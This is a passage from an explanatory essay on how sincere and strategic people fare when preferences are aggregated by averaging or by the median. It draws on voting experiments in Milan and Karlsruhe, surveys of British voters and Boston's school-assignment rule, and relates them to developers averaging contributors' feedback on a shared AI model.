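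For a true average of 0.5, the lowest possible outcome is 0.29. It occurs when about 71% of people want 0.29 and are strategic, while the other 29% want 1. This mirrors the earlier group, in which 71 people wanted 0.7 and 29 wanted 0. In this worst case for the developer, the minority again wants the end of the scale, so it cannot respond by exaggerating.

The limits are tighter if few people are strategic. Only a strategic person who wants *y* or less can report a lower setting than they want and so pull the mean down, and by at most *y*. This means that *μ* − *y* is at most *s* × *y*, or

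*y* ≥ *μ*/(1 + *s*).

If the true average is 0.5, strategic contributors can't push the outcome below 0.45 when they make up 10% of the population, or below 0.38 when they make up 30%. The outcome can reach the limit of 0.29 only when about 71% are strategic.

Renault and Trannoy also work out the range of possible medians for a given true average. When the true average *μ* is 0.4, the median can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8, while averaging gives a result between 0.23 and 0.63 for any mixture of sincere and strategic people. Averaging has the narrower range whenever the true average is between 0.25 and 0.75. The median can still be closer to the true average in a particular group, as it is in the last table when only one side exaggerates.

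A developer can also use the inequality in reverse, to estimate what people want from what they report. Suppose it receives 60 reports of 0 and 40 of 0.8, with a mean of 0.32. If everyone either exaggerates fully or not at all, the reports of 0.8 are almost certainly honest, while the people who reported 0 may want anything from 0 to 0.32. The true average therefore lies between 0.32 and 0.51. The reports alone can't narrow this range, because someone who wants 0 and someone who wants 0.3 can both report 0.

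The limits still hold when people exaggerate only part of the way, but they can fail when people exaggerate in the wrong direction. This is because the limits assume that strategic people judge correctly whether the outcome will be higher or lower than they want. If 100 people all want 0.5 but each expects the others to report lower values, they may all report 1, and the outcome is then 1.

### Published models of mixed voting

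Most published models that combine honest and strategic voters concern elections, in which one candidate wins. *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* (2010) contains what its author believed was the first model to address such differences explicitly. The voting method most similar to the mean rule is score voting, also called range voting, in which voters give each candidate a number and the highest total or average wins. Exaggeration works similarly there, since a strategic voter gives every candidate either the highest or the lowest score. The blog post *range voting harmful* (2024) suggests that telling everyone to use only those two scores would reduce honest voters' disadvantage. If everyone did so in the example with 60 and 40 people, the result would be 0.40 however many were strategic.

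Ten exaggerators may change the winner of an election if the race is close, but not if one candidate is far ahead. The main difference under the mean rule is that every exaggerated report shifts the outcome a little. Ten organised people will move it by 0.03 if nobody else changes their report.

In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues studied a coalition that wants one candidate to win while everybody else votes honestly. The coalition knows only how likely the others' possible votes are, and it casts the ballots that give its candidate the best chance. They found that even when manipulation was likely to work, the loss of welfare was slight and often negligible. One reason is that a coalition succeeds more easily with a candidate honest voters already like.

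Score voting also did well in simulations where one candidate's supporters were more strategic than another's, although critics had suggested it would fail in that situation. According to *Range voting with mixtures of honest and strategic voters (Executive Summary)*, it had the lowest "Bayesian regret" of the methods compared, even under conditions designed to make the imbalance a severe problem. Bayesian regret measures how far an election falls short of the greatest possible average satisfaction.

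These averages are a poor guide to how minorities fare, because total welfare can fall only slightly, or not at all, when one group gains a lot at another's expense. In the example with 60 and 40 people, the average distance between the outcome and what people want is 0.24 when everyone is honest. When only the majority exaggerates, it falls to about 0.20, so the group as a whole gains by this measure, even though the minority loses nine tenths of its protection.

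Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, address more directly who gains. They allow only voters with identical preferences to be strategic and assume that all others are sincere. They show that when voters rank the options, a group can harm itself if too many of its members exaggerate. In one of their examples, four people use the Borda count. Two of them prefer A to B to C, and honest votes elect B. If one of the two falsely ranks B last, A wins on a tie-break. If both do it, their least favorite option, C, wins.

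This "overshooting" can happen under the mean rule too. Suppose again that 90 people want 0.2 and 10 want 0.9, so the honest mean is 0.27. If 35 of the 90 report 0, the outcome is exactly 0.2. If more than 70 do, it falls below 0.13, and the 90 are worse off than if they had all been honest. The formula for mixed groups rules this out by assuming that strategic people adjust their reports until none of them can gain. A large majority that can't coordinate or revise its reports might end up worse off by exaggerating. If too few people exaggerate to reach the outcome they want, they can't harm their own side this way, because each exaggerated report moves the mean closer to that outcome.

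Whether one side exaggerates more than the other is disputed. The Center for Election Science, an American organisation that studies voting methods, includes "one-sided strategy" in its simulations, in which the runner-up's supporters vote strategically while the front-runner's supporters vote honestly. It considers this unlikely in practice, because the front-runner's supporters would probably retaliate if they saw the other side organising. Contributors to a shared model have less chance to retaliate because they don't see one another's reports, and a minority at the end of the scale couldn't retaliate even if it saw them.

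Smith (2018), in *STAR voting*, explains that his earlier simulations in effect tossed the same weighted coin for every voter to decide who was strategic, which made every group equally strategic. He accepts that score voting is comparatively vulnerable if some groups are more strategic than others, but writes that in about 20 years of looking he had seen no evidence that real voters differ in this way.

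## Who exaggerates: two laboratory experiments and surveys of British voters

Real ballots rarely show who is strategic, because an honest report and an exaggerated one can look the same. Economists avoid this problem in the laboratory by assigning participants a preferred outcome and paying them more the closer the result comes to it. In such experiments in Milan and Karlsruhe, few people reported honestly under the mean rule. Political scientists have instead compared how survey respondents voted with how much they liked each party. They found that some groups of voters are more strategic than others. Smith, writing about score voting in 2018, said he had seen no evidence of such a difference.

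### Choosing a number from 0 to 20

*A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with students at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Each session had 21 participants. The researchers assigned each participant a number from 0 to 20 as their preferred setting, then asked them to choose a number on the same scale. The outcome was the average of the 21 choices. Participants earned 20 points minus the distance between the outcome and their assigned number, and each point was worth 15 cents. The instructions never mentioned voting or parties, to keep people's feelings about elections from affecting their choices.

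The participants played 25 rounds. In one version, 84 people knew that each number from 0 to 20 belonged to exactly one person in the room. In another, 84 different people knew only their own number.

In equilibrium, everyone below 10 reports 0, everyone above 10 reports 20, and a person at exactly 10 reports 10. When each number belongs to one person, the outcome is 10, the same as if everyone had been honest, because the two sides have equal room to exaggerate and cancel each other out. The experiment can therefore show how people behave under the mean rule, but not what happens to a minority when one side exaggerates more than the other.

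De Sinopoli and colleagues counted a choice as strategic only if it was exactly the 0 or 20 that the theory predicts, and as sincere only if it was exactly the participant's own number. Full information made almost no difference to how often people made either choice. With it, 44.4% of choices were strategic and 8.9% were sincere, compared with 44% and 8.2% when people knew only their own number.

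Nearly half of the choices fit neither definition. When the researchers also accepted choices within one point of each target, the strategic share with full information rose to 48.9% and the sincere share to 14.2%, which still left more than a third unclassified. Some of those choices were probably partial exaggerations, such as a report of 2 from someone at 5. These also move the mean, so 44.4% may understate how common exaggeration was. However, only 35% of participants never reported their own number.

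### People in the middle exaggerated least often

The share of strategic choices depended heavily on where people stood on the scale. The table shows this share under full information, next to each group's average room to exaggerate. The last column multiplies the two to give a rough measure, which leaves out partial exaggeration, of how hard an average member of each group pulled on the mean.

| Group | Assigned numbers | Strategic choices | Average room to exaggerate | Average pull |
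| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremists | 1–3 and 17–19 | 58% | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| Moderates | 4–7 and 13–16 | 44% | 5.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Centrists | 8, 9, 11 and 12 | 23% | 8.5 points | 2.0 points |

Centrists had the most room to exaggerate, but they did so so rarely that moderates shifted the result more. Extremists had little room to exaggerate, though they were the most likely to do it.

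The financial incentive doesn't explain the pattern. If the other 20 people average 10, someone whose number is 9 gains 0.43 points by reporting 0 instead, whereas someone whose number is 2 gains only about 0.1. Participants' expectations don't explain it either. In the first five rounds, the researchers asked participants to guess the average of the others' choices, and the guesses did not seem to depend on a person's own number. Even among people who expected an average of 10, many chose a number near the middle or at the wrong end of the scale.

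De Sinopoli and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to reporting the outcome they expect, and that this mistake hurts centrists less. That is plausible for someone who isn't sure whether the outcome will be above or below their number. But someone who is certain that the others will average 10 loses the same amount by reporting 10 instead of 0, whether their number is 9 or 2. A simpler possibility is that people are more reluctant to report 0 when their number is 9 than when it is 2, because 0 is further from what they want.

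The measure is also less reliable for centrists. If the others average 8, someone at 9 does best by reporting 20, but the researchers counted only a report of 0 as strategic. The true gap between centrists and extremists may therefore be smaller than the one in the table.

### What feedback taught them

In the first five rounds, participants got a new number each round and never saw the outcome. Only about 25% of choices were strategic when participants had full information, and 27% when they did not. Neither figure rose significantly over the five rounds.

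For the next 15 rounds, the researchers showed everyone the average after each round and let them keep the same number for five rounds at a time. The table shows the results for people who knew only their own number.

| Rounds with feedback | Strategic choices, first two rounds | Strategic choices, last two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First number | 30% | 51% |
| Second number | 39% | 60% |
| Third number | 46% | 58% |

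Each time these participants received a new number, some stopped choosing strategically and had to find the best report again. They had partly learned what worked for one number, without fully understanding the rule. In the final five rounds, everyone got a new number each round and still saw the outcomes. Strategic choices were about as common as in the previous 15 rounds and much more common than before any feedback, so some of the learning lasted.

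The rounds without feedback always came first, so the effect of feedback is hard to separate from that of practice. But people seem to have learned little from practice alone, since the strategic share didn't rise until they saw the outcomes.

Participants who had taken a course in game theory were more likely to choose strategically, and women were less likely than men to do so. In the researchers' statistical model, the two differences were about the same size. The researchers suggest that women might be more reluctant to exaggerate if they regard it as lying, but they did not test this. About 86% of the participants studied economics, so the results may not apply to a more typical group of people.

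A further 84 students played the same game under the median rule. Honest reporting is always a best choice under this rule, yet only 19.6% of choices were exactly sincere. This was more than twice the share under the mean rule, but it did not grow with feedback. Much of the misreporting did not affect the median, such as a report of 18 from someone whose number was 14 when the median was 10. While participants had their third fixed number, about 17% of choices were sincere and another 61% were on the same side of the previous outcome as the person's own number. Some misreports did change the outcome. Honest reports would have produced a median of 10 in every round, but the actual median fluctuated and never settled there.

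### Dividing a budget among three projects

*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) describes an experiment with a harder task than the one in Milan, where a person could exaggerate in only two directions. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Each person had a preferred division and earned up to €2 a round, with the payment falling steeply as the outcome moved away from that division. They played five rounds knowing only their own preferred division, then three knowing everyone's, and repeated this with other sets of preferences.

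Sixty of the 120 people used the mean rule. Their groups produced 288 outcomes, and none matched what honest reports would have given. A single misreport among five people is usually enough to change an average, so the individual reports are better evidence of how common misreporting was. Only 5.7% of reports were sincere, excluding cases where honesty was the best choice in equilibrium. When participants didn't know the others' preferences, the sincere share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

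People who misreport don't always do it skillfully. About 36% of reports exactly matched the equilibrium Puppe and Rollmann expected people to find, and 49% matched it or came close. A similar share, 47%, were the best response to what the rest of the group had done in the previous round. So roughly half of the reports were neither honest nor close to the predicted strategy.

With three projects, exaggerating in the obvious direction can backfire. In one set of preferences, a participant wanted to give 30 units to the first project, 15 to the second and 55 to the third. The obvious exaggeration is to request all 100 for the third. But in equilibrium, three of the other four people already do that, and the fourth requests all 100 for the second. The table shows what the participant can achieve if the others behave this way. Distance is the sum of the differences from the preferred division.

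| The participant's report | Outcome | Distance | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything to the third project | 0, 20, 80 | 60 | 22 cents |
| Honest: 30, 15, 55 | 6, 23, 71 | 48 | 25 cents |
| Everything to the first project | 20, 20, 60 | 20 | 42 cents |

The participant does best by asking for everything to go to a project they like only moderately, because the others have neglected it. The obvious exaggeration leaves them worse off than reporting honestly would. With this set of preferences, only 11% of reports matched the equilibrium, though 28% were best responses to the previous round. Reports also stayed closer to what people really wanted than with the other sets.

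A shared model has many features too. If a developer averaged reports about each feature separately, contributors would face the easy choice on every scale, as in Milan. If more of one feature meant less of another, as with the three projects, they would face the harder problem, and those who could work out the best report would have an advantage over those who only knew that exaggeration can help.

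In a questionnaire afterwards, a few participants said they had deliberately made odd choices, accepting a lower payment in one round to mislead the others and gain in the next. That strategy only makes sense in a small group that meets repeatedly.

The other 60 people used a version of the median rule, which takes the middle figure for each project and then scales the three figures to add up to 100. They reported honestly 19% of the time, close to the figure for the median rule in Milan. They also earned more than those under the mean rule, about 39 cents a round compared with 33, although the expected equilibrium outcomes were identical under both rules. Scaling the medians lets some people gain by misreporting. In two of the four sets of preferences, one participant could have got exactly what they wanted this way, but nobody worked out how. This protection depends on people's limited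 ability to calculate, and AI tools could remove that limit.

Other experiments with a single scale also found misreporting, but to differing degrees. Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had participants choose the quantity of a public good by averaging their reports. Misreporting was fairly mild, and outcomes seemed to lie between the honest and the fully strategic ones. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, studied rules that discard some of the highest and lowest reports before averaging the rest. Participants kept exaggerating unless the rule discarded nearly all reports, which makes it almost the same as the median rule.

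### The same rule with real donations

The strongest reason to doubt that laboratory behaviour carries over to real decisions comes from the same two researchers. In *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations*, Puppe and Rollmann (2022) e-mailed 510 students, inviting them to divide real donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. The students were in 30 groups of 17, each with €100 to give. Half of the groups used the mean rule and half the median rule. The invitation explained how the rule worked, and 140 students took part.

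The researchers hadn't assigned these students preferences, so they couldn't see directly who exaggerated, but they could compare the two rules. If people exaggerated under the mean rule, their reports should have been more extreme than under the median rule. Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference in the average report or the spread of reports. With 74 people under one rule and 66 under the other, they could have missed a small effect, but they should have detected exaggeration as common as in the laboratory.

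The students' own accounts are consistent with this. Only 5 of the 74 students under the mean rule said they had reported something other than what they wanted. Four of those five reports were at or near the best response to what the student expected the others to do. Under the median rule, where misreporting is rarely useful, 6 of 66 said they had misreported. Students may be reluctant to admit exaggerating, so the true numbers could be higher.

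By the researchers' classification, 81% of the students under the mean rule overestimated how much their vote had changed the outcome, so a belief that their votes hardly counted is unlikely to explain their honesty. In the donation vote, unlike in the laboratory, the students had no money of their own at stake, voted only once, and never saw a result they could respond to in another round. Some may also have considered fairness. One student thought an equal split would be best for everyone but asked for €80 for the workshop because they didn't expect to use the garden.

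Men were more likely than women to ask for almost all the money to go to one project (26% compared with 9%). However, these figures combine both rules, and votes were no more extreme under the mean rule than under the other rule, so many of the men may simply have wanted that outcome.

### Which voters are strategic

Most participants in these experiments were university students. Eggers and Vivyan (2019) studied a broader group in *Who votes more strategically?*, using surveys of 24,923 voters from the British general elections of 2005, 2010 and 2015.

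Britain elects members of parliament by plurality, meaning that the candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins. A strategic voter may therefore abandon a favourite who has no chance of winning. In Oxford West and Abingdon in 2010, the Conservative narrowly beat the Liberal Democrat, and the Greens came far behind. A Green supporter who liked the Liberal Democrats and disliked the Conservatives would have done better to vote Liberal Democrat.

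Eggers and Vivyan calculated this incentive for every respondent from the person's ratings of the parties on a scale from 0 to 10 and the estimated chance that any two candidates would tie for first place. About a third of respondents could expect a better result from voting for someone other than their favourite, and 38.7% of these voted for the most useful alternative. Among those who could expect a better result from voting for their favourite, 3.5% voted for the most useful alternative instead. Eggers and Vivyan call the difference, about 0.35, "strategic responsiveness". It would be 1 if everyone always cast the most effective vote, and 0 if the incentive made no difference.

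| Voters | Strategic responsiveness |
| --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 0.28 |
| Aged 30 to 59 | 0.36 |
| Aged 60 or over | 0.38 |
| Low income | 0.33 |
| Middle income | 0.34 |
| High income | 0.40 |
| School qualifications up to about age 16, or none | 0.35 |
| School qualifications up to about age 18 | 0.33 |
| University degree or equivalent | 0.37 |
| Men | 0.34 |
| Women | 0.36 |

Older and richer voters were more strategic, while education made little difference. The age and income gaps barely changed when Eggers and Vivyan compared people with incentives of similar strength. The age gap was fairly stable across the three elections, but the income gap varied.

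Political knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap by age or the gap by income. Voters who correctly predicted the local winner were more strategic, but both gaps remained after accounting for this and other signs of political knowledge. The age gap shrank considerably when Eggers and Vivyan accounted for people's views on whether one should vote for one's favourite party even if it is unlikely to win. Young people may get more satisfaction from expressing what they believe, or care more about helping a small party grow. If so, teaching them how the voting rule works would not close the gap.

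*Who Votes More Strategically? Evidence from Canada* found that education did matter in Canada, where better-educated and richer voters were more strategic. Women and older voters were too, by smaller margins. Richer and older voters were therefore more strategic in both countries. The evidence on sex is contradictory, since men exaggerated more in Milan but women voted slightly more strategically in both national surveys.

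A strategic voter in a plurality election has to desert their favourite, whereas contributors under the mean rule gain by asking for more of what they already want. Party loyalty could therefore discourage strategic voting without discouraging exaggeration. Voters also have to know which candidates can win locally, while contributors under the mean rule usually only need to know on which side of their preferred setting the outcome will fall. The surveys are good evidence that people differ in how strategically they act, but they don't show how many contributors would exaggerate.

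### From voters to contributors

None of these people contributed to a shared AI model. Like the Karlsruhe students who divided a donation, a user who answers one questionnaire about a chatbot has real preferences, no payment that depends on the result and no second round. Someone who gives ratings for months has more opportunity to learn, as the participants in Milan did, but those participants saw the average of 21 reports within moments. A contributor among thousands may wait months for a new version of the model and can't tell which changes came from the ratings.

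Learning could still create large differences between contributors. The table illustrates this with the earlier group of 60 people who want a setting of 0.3 and 40 who want 0.8, where honest averaging gives the 40 a protection of 0.20. It uses rates of strategic behaviour from Milan (about 25% before feedback and up to 60% after it) and from Britain (0.28 for the youngest voters and 0.38 for the oldest). The British figures measure something else, so they are included only to show the effect of a gap of that size.

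| Majority who exaggerate | Minority who exaggerate | Outcome | Protection of the 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 25% | 0.475 | 0.175 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.440 | 0.140 |
| 60% | 25% | 0.412 | 0.112 |
| 25% | 60% | 0.503 | 0.203 |
| 38% | 28% | 0.454 | 0.154 |
| 28% | 38% | 0.480 | 0.180 |

A gap as large as the one between young and old British voters changes the minority's protection by 0.026, depending on which side is more strategic. The gap between inexperienced and experienced participants in Milan changes it by 0.091. On these figures, a developer has less reason to worry about the average age of each side than about whether one side has had more chances to see how its reports affect the model.

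Unequal skill harms a minority in this way only if the more strategic people also tend to want something different from the minority. Neither laboratory experiment could test for a link between skill and preference, because the researchers assigned the preferences. The British surveys could test for one, but the difference was small. Strategic responsiveness was 0.37 among people who preferred Labour to the Conservatives and 0.34 among those who preferred the Conservatives. There is no reason to expect a similar difference between people who want a blunt chatbot and people who want a gentle one.

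Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2025), in *How Aggregation Functions in Mass-Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes*, hypothesise that large online consultations may encourage extreme proposals when they summarise participants' views and show them the summary. The Milan results make this plausible, since strategic choices became common only after people saw the outcomes. A developer could test the hypothesis by adapting the donation experiment, randomly telling some contributors that it will average their reports and others that it will take the median, then checking which group's reports are more extreme. This would reveal exaggeration without the developer having to know what any contributor truly wants, and repeating the test after each new version of the model would show whether contributors were learning.

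## Boston's school assignment: families who knew how to play and families who did not

From 1999 to 2005, Boston assigned children to its public schools by a rule that rewarded families for misreporting their preferences. Some parents met to work out how to rank schools. Others wasted their second choice on a school that filled up with children who had listed it first. The case shows what happens when sincere and strategic people use the same procedure for years and care a great deal about the result, although the rule did not average their rankings. Economists still disagree about whether the sincere families would have been better off without the rule.

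### How an honest first choice can cost a family its second

Families ranked up to five schools. Each school had an order of priority, which favoured children already entitled to a place, children with a sibling at the school and, for half of the seats, children who lived nearby. A lottery number settled ties. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, describe how the city then filled the places:

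1. Each school looks only at the children who listed it first and admits them in order of priority until it runs out of seats or applicants.
2. Each school that still has seats looks at the remaining children who listed it second and admits them in the same way.
3. The later rounds do the same for third, fourth and fifth choices.

Every admission is final, so a child rejected by their first-choice school may lose a seat at their second choice to children with lower priority there.

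*Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) gives an example with three schools and four children, here called Kim, Leo, Mia and Nora. School A has two seats, and B and C have one each. Kim and Leo like A best, then B, then C. Mia and Nora like B best, then A, then C. Nora has the highest priority at A, followed by Kim, Leo and Mia. At B, Mia comes first and Nora second.

If all four families rank the schools honestly, B admits Mia in the first round and rejects Nora. Nora has the highest priority at A, but Kim and Leo take both of its seats in the same round, so she goes to C, the school she likes least. If her family had listed A first, she would have got in and Leo would have gone to C.

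### The West Zone Parents Group

In its school guide, the city told parents they would have a better chance of getting their "first choice" if they considered less popular schools. The West Zone Parents Group, about 180 volunteers who met regularly before each application season, gave more precise advice. According to the minutes of its introductory meeting in October 2003, the group recommended two strategies. A family could put a school it liked that had few applicants at the top of its list, or put a popular school first and a "safe" one second.

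Members also exchanged news by e-mail. In January 2005, one parent who planned to list the Philbrick school second asked whether many others were listing it first, fearing that only first choices would get in. Another replied with an estimate of how many siblings would be entering and the number of families they knew who were listing it first. The group therefore gave members both an understanding of the rule and the current information they needed to exploit it.

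City officials were sceptical at first when the economists suggested that parents ranked schools strategically. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. The economists then asked whether every nearby family ranked it first. The officials said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

The lists for 2001–02 show the same thinking. The Lyndon had 50 seats, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. For the Quincy, another popular elementary school, the numbers were 187 and 35. The other schools in the Lyndon's part of the city had a proportionally much smaller drop, from 839 first choices to 655 second choices.

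Not every family knew this. The Timilty, a middle school that took children from the whole city, had 263 seats. It was the first choice of 618 families, the second choice of 536 and the third choice of 388, although nobody who listed it second or third could get in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that parents who applied to citywide schools lacked the support of a neighbourhood group. This is plausible, but they did not compare the group's members with other parents.

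### Families who ranked badly

The economists could not see which schools families truly wanted, so they looked for a choice that would be a mistake whatever a family wanted. If more families list a school first than it has seats, it fills up in the first round. Listing it second therefore gains a child nothing, and may lose them a seat at another school that fills up in the second round.

In 2001–02, 19% of the children in the study (2,910 of 15,135) listed two such schools as their top choices. Of these, 27% got none of the schools they listed, compared with less than 2% of the other children. Most of this gap probably has causes other than the mistake itself, since families who apply to popular schools run a higher risk of rejection and many of the other children had a guaranteed place.

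A better measure is how many rejected children would have got into a school on their list if their families had left out their second choice. The economists put this at 63 of the 782. Leaving out the first choice instead would have helped 308, but some of those families may have been right to gamble on a school they badly wanted. The figure of 63 counts only one kind of error, so it is a lower bound on the number of families whose poor ranking led to a rejection, but it is still small in a group of 15,135.

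*Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009) objects that some of these lists may have been reasonable when families wrote them, because nobody could be sure in advance which schools would fill up. This is a fair point about schools whose popularity varied, but it is less convincing for the 15 elementary schools that had more first choices than places in each of five years. Parents could find out from the city's information centres which schools were popular, so making this information available was not enough to put all families on an equal footing.

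### Losing priority by being honest

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, analyzed the rule when some students are sincere and the rest are strategic. They assume that each strategic student submits the best possible list given everyone else's. The outcome is then the same as if the city had rewritten each school's priority order. The new order starts with all the strategic students and the sincere students who rank that school first, followed by the sincere students who rank it second, then third, and so on. Seats are assigned so that nobody misses out on a school they prefer while a student with lower priority in the new order gets in.

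Suppose Nora is the only sincere student in the example. Because A is her second choice, she falls from first to last in the order there, and Kim and Leo get its two seats. If she becomes strategic, she returns to the top and Leo goes to C. Leo therefore benefits from Nora's honesty, even though he does not need to misreport anything himself.

Pathak and Sönmez prove that a strategic student does at least as well under Boston's old rule as under the strategyproof rule that replaced it, provided the strategic students reach the best of several possible equilibria. But in their tests with Boston data, the choice of equilibrium affected less than one student per grade on average.

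They also show that when a sincere student becomes strategic, no other strategic student gains and some may lose. This makes it odd that parents would teach one another strategy. Pathak and Sönmez suggest that the West Zone Parents Group may also have helped its members coordinate, for example by keeping them from competing for the same seats. At a public hearing in June 2005, the group's leader opposed changing the rule and asked instead for more resources to inform parents.

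The old rule could benefit some sincere students at the expense of others. One who liked a school best moved ahead of sincere students who liked it second best, even those with higher priority there.

### Boston changes the rule

In May 2005, the superintendent of Boston's schools, Thomas Payzant, recommended a rule called deferred acceptance. Children apply to their first choice, as before, but schools accept them only provisionally. A rejected child applies to the next school on their list. That school compares the newcomer with the children it has already accepted and keeps those with the highest priority, even if this means dropping one of them. The process ends when there are no more rejections.

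In the example, B rejects Nora, who then applies to A and takes Leo's place. B has no room for Leo either, so he goes to C. Nora gets into A with an honest list, whereas under the old rule she would have had to misreport her preferences. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof for students because they never lose priority at other schools by applying to a popular one first.

Payzant argued that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who do not strategise or do it badly. It would also let officials give parents simple advice and learn from families' lists which schools they really wanted. At the hearing in June, a parent who had been through the process 12 times with four children described having to tell callers not to list their real first choice first. The parent said the old rule angered parents who understood it and hurt those who did not.

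Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that the Boston School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance on 20 July 2005. Some parents had objected. At a hearing in 2004, one complained that the change would take away what little power parents had, and that officials talked "as if strategizing is a dirty word". Seattle later replaced a version of deferred acceptance with a version of Boston's old rule.

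### How sincere families can gain from the old rule

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda gave a reason to take that parent's complaint seriously. Pathak and Sönmez assume that schools rank every student in a strict order and that strategic students know this order and everyone else's preferences. In reality, many children have the same priority, and a lottery decides between them after their families submit their lists. A strategic family then can't single out a sincere one and take its seat. If most families agree on which schools are best, some strategic families will avoid the most popular one, which improves the odds for everyone who still lists it first.

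They illustrate this with six students and three schools that have two seats each. All six rank the schools in the same order. Four value the best, middle and worst schools at 0.8, 0.2 and 0, while the other two prefer the best school less strongly, with values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Half of each group is sincere and half is strategic. Under deferred acceptance, a lottery gives everyone an equal chance at each school. Under the old rule, the strategic student with the weaker preference lists the middle school first and is sure to get in. Only five students then compete for the two seats at the best school, so each one's chance of getting in there rises from 33% to 40%.

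| Student | Deferred acceptance | Old rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong preference for the best school, sincere or strategic | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Weaker preference, sincere | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Weaker preference, strategic | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Two of the three sincere students gain from the old rule. The third loses slightly, because the middle school would have suited them nearly as well and is harder to get into under that rule. The old rule improves the average result because it lets families show how strongly they prefer one school to another. A family that gives up its chance at the best school for a safe place at the second reveals that the difference matters less to it than to others. The lottery under deferred acceptance doesn't take the strength of these preferences into account.

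Apesteguia and Ballester (2011), in *Welfare of Naive and Sophisticated Players in School Choice*, show that sincere students might choose the old rule if they had to decide before knowing how strongly they would prefer one school to another. To illustrate with their model, suppose 100 students compete for 30 seats at the best school, 40 at the middle one and 30 at the worst. The best school is worth 1 to everyone and the worst is worth 0. The middle school is worth 0.8 to 40 of the students and 0.2 to the other 60, and half of each group is strategic.

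Under the old rule, the 20 strategic students who value the middle school at 0.8 list it first and get in. This raises a sincere student's chance of a place at the best school from 30% to 37.5% and lowers their chance at the middle school from 40% to 25%. Averaged over both groups, a sincere student's result improves from 0.476 to 0.485, while a strategic student's improves from 0.476 to 0.575, a gain about eleven times as large. Sincere students can therefore have reason to prefer the old rule even though most of its benefit goes to strategic students.

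The old rule may also help children who live near bad schools. A family has to list a good local school first to keep its priority there, so it gives up competing for other good schools. In an example by Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, this gives a child from the worst school's neighbourhood a 25% chance of getting into the best school instead of 20%, but also a 67% chance of ending up at the worst school instead of 50%.

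Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2018) found in *Playing on a Level Field* that sincerity can even be an advantage. If other families know that one family will list a popular school first regardless, some of them will list a different school first, and the sincere family will face less competition. In their model of large school systems with random preferences, a fixed share of students would do better if they were sincere and others knew it. Families can't tell whether a particular stranger is sincere, so the advantage is more likely to go to a recognisable group, such as a neighbourhood known for honest lists.

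In the same model, many sincere students prefer the old rule and many prefer deferred acceptance, and strategic students are split too. The evidence from real cities is also mixed. According to Babaioff and colleagues, researchers found that both kinds of student did better under a version of the old rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, and that strategic students gained more. In Amsterdam, researchers found that students did better under deferred acceptance.

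### Overcautious parents in Beijing

Payzant also argued that the old rule favoured families with the time, resources and knowledge to do research. In *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* (2009, revised until 2017), the economist Yinghua He tested this with data on 914 children who could apply to four middle schools in 1999. The schools used Boston's rule but gave no child priority, so a lottery settled every tie.

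Parents seemed to understand the rule but were too cautious. They avoided listing the best school first more often than they should have, given what other parents were doing. There was no evidence that richer or better-educated parents were more skilled. Poorer parents paid more attention to the uncertainty, but this did not make them less cautious and sometimes made them more so. Wealth still helped, because richer families had better alternatives if they were unhappy with the result and so could more often risk listing the schools they really wanted.

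The table gives He's estimates of what would happen to two kinds of parent if Beijing switched to deferred acceptance. In the first two rows, other parents behave as they did in 1999. In the last two, every parent is either sincere or perfectly strategic.

| Parent | Other parents | Better off after the switch | Worse off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sincere | As in 1999 | 27% | 55% |
| Strategic | As in 1999 | 15% | 66% |
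| Sincere | Sincere or strategic | 39% | 42% |
| Strategic | Sincere or strategic | 20% | 61% |

If other parents behaved as they did in 1999, the switch would hurt the average sincere parent as much as living 8% further from school, and a strategic parent as much as living 40% further. Even sincere parents would lose, partly because other parents' caution leaves more room at the best school for anyone who lists it first. If everyone were either sincere or perfectly strategic, sincere parents would gain from the switch on average as long as they made up less than 80% of the population.

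The size of these effects is uncertain. In a May 2012 version of the paper, He estimated the sincere parent's loss as equivalent to tripling the distance to school, with 71.5% worse off and 8% better off. In both versions, the switch would have hurt most sincere parents, given how others behaved, and strategic parents would have lost more.

### Scarce places and a shared outcome

Like Nora, sincere people do worse under averaging when others use the rule more skillfully. In the earlier example, where 60 people want a setting of 0.3 and 40 want 0.8, the 40 lose nearly all their protection if only the 60 exaggerate.

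They are still slightly better off than under the median rule, just as some sincere students did better under Boston's old rule than they would have under deferred acceptance. So even when strategic people take advantage of sincere ones, a strategyproof rule may not serve the sincere ones better. That depends on what each group wants. In the earlier example with equally large groups at 0.3 and 0.7, one-sided exaggeration left the sincere group worse off than it would have been under the median rule.

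But sincere people gain from strategic ones for different reasons in school assignment and in a shared model. School places are limited, and each goes to one student, so a sincere student gains when a strategic one goes elsewhere. Contributors to a shared model all get the same model, so a sincere contributor gains only when others exaggerate in the direction he or she favours, and then gains as much as anyone else who wants the same result.

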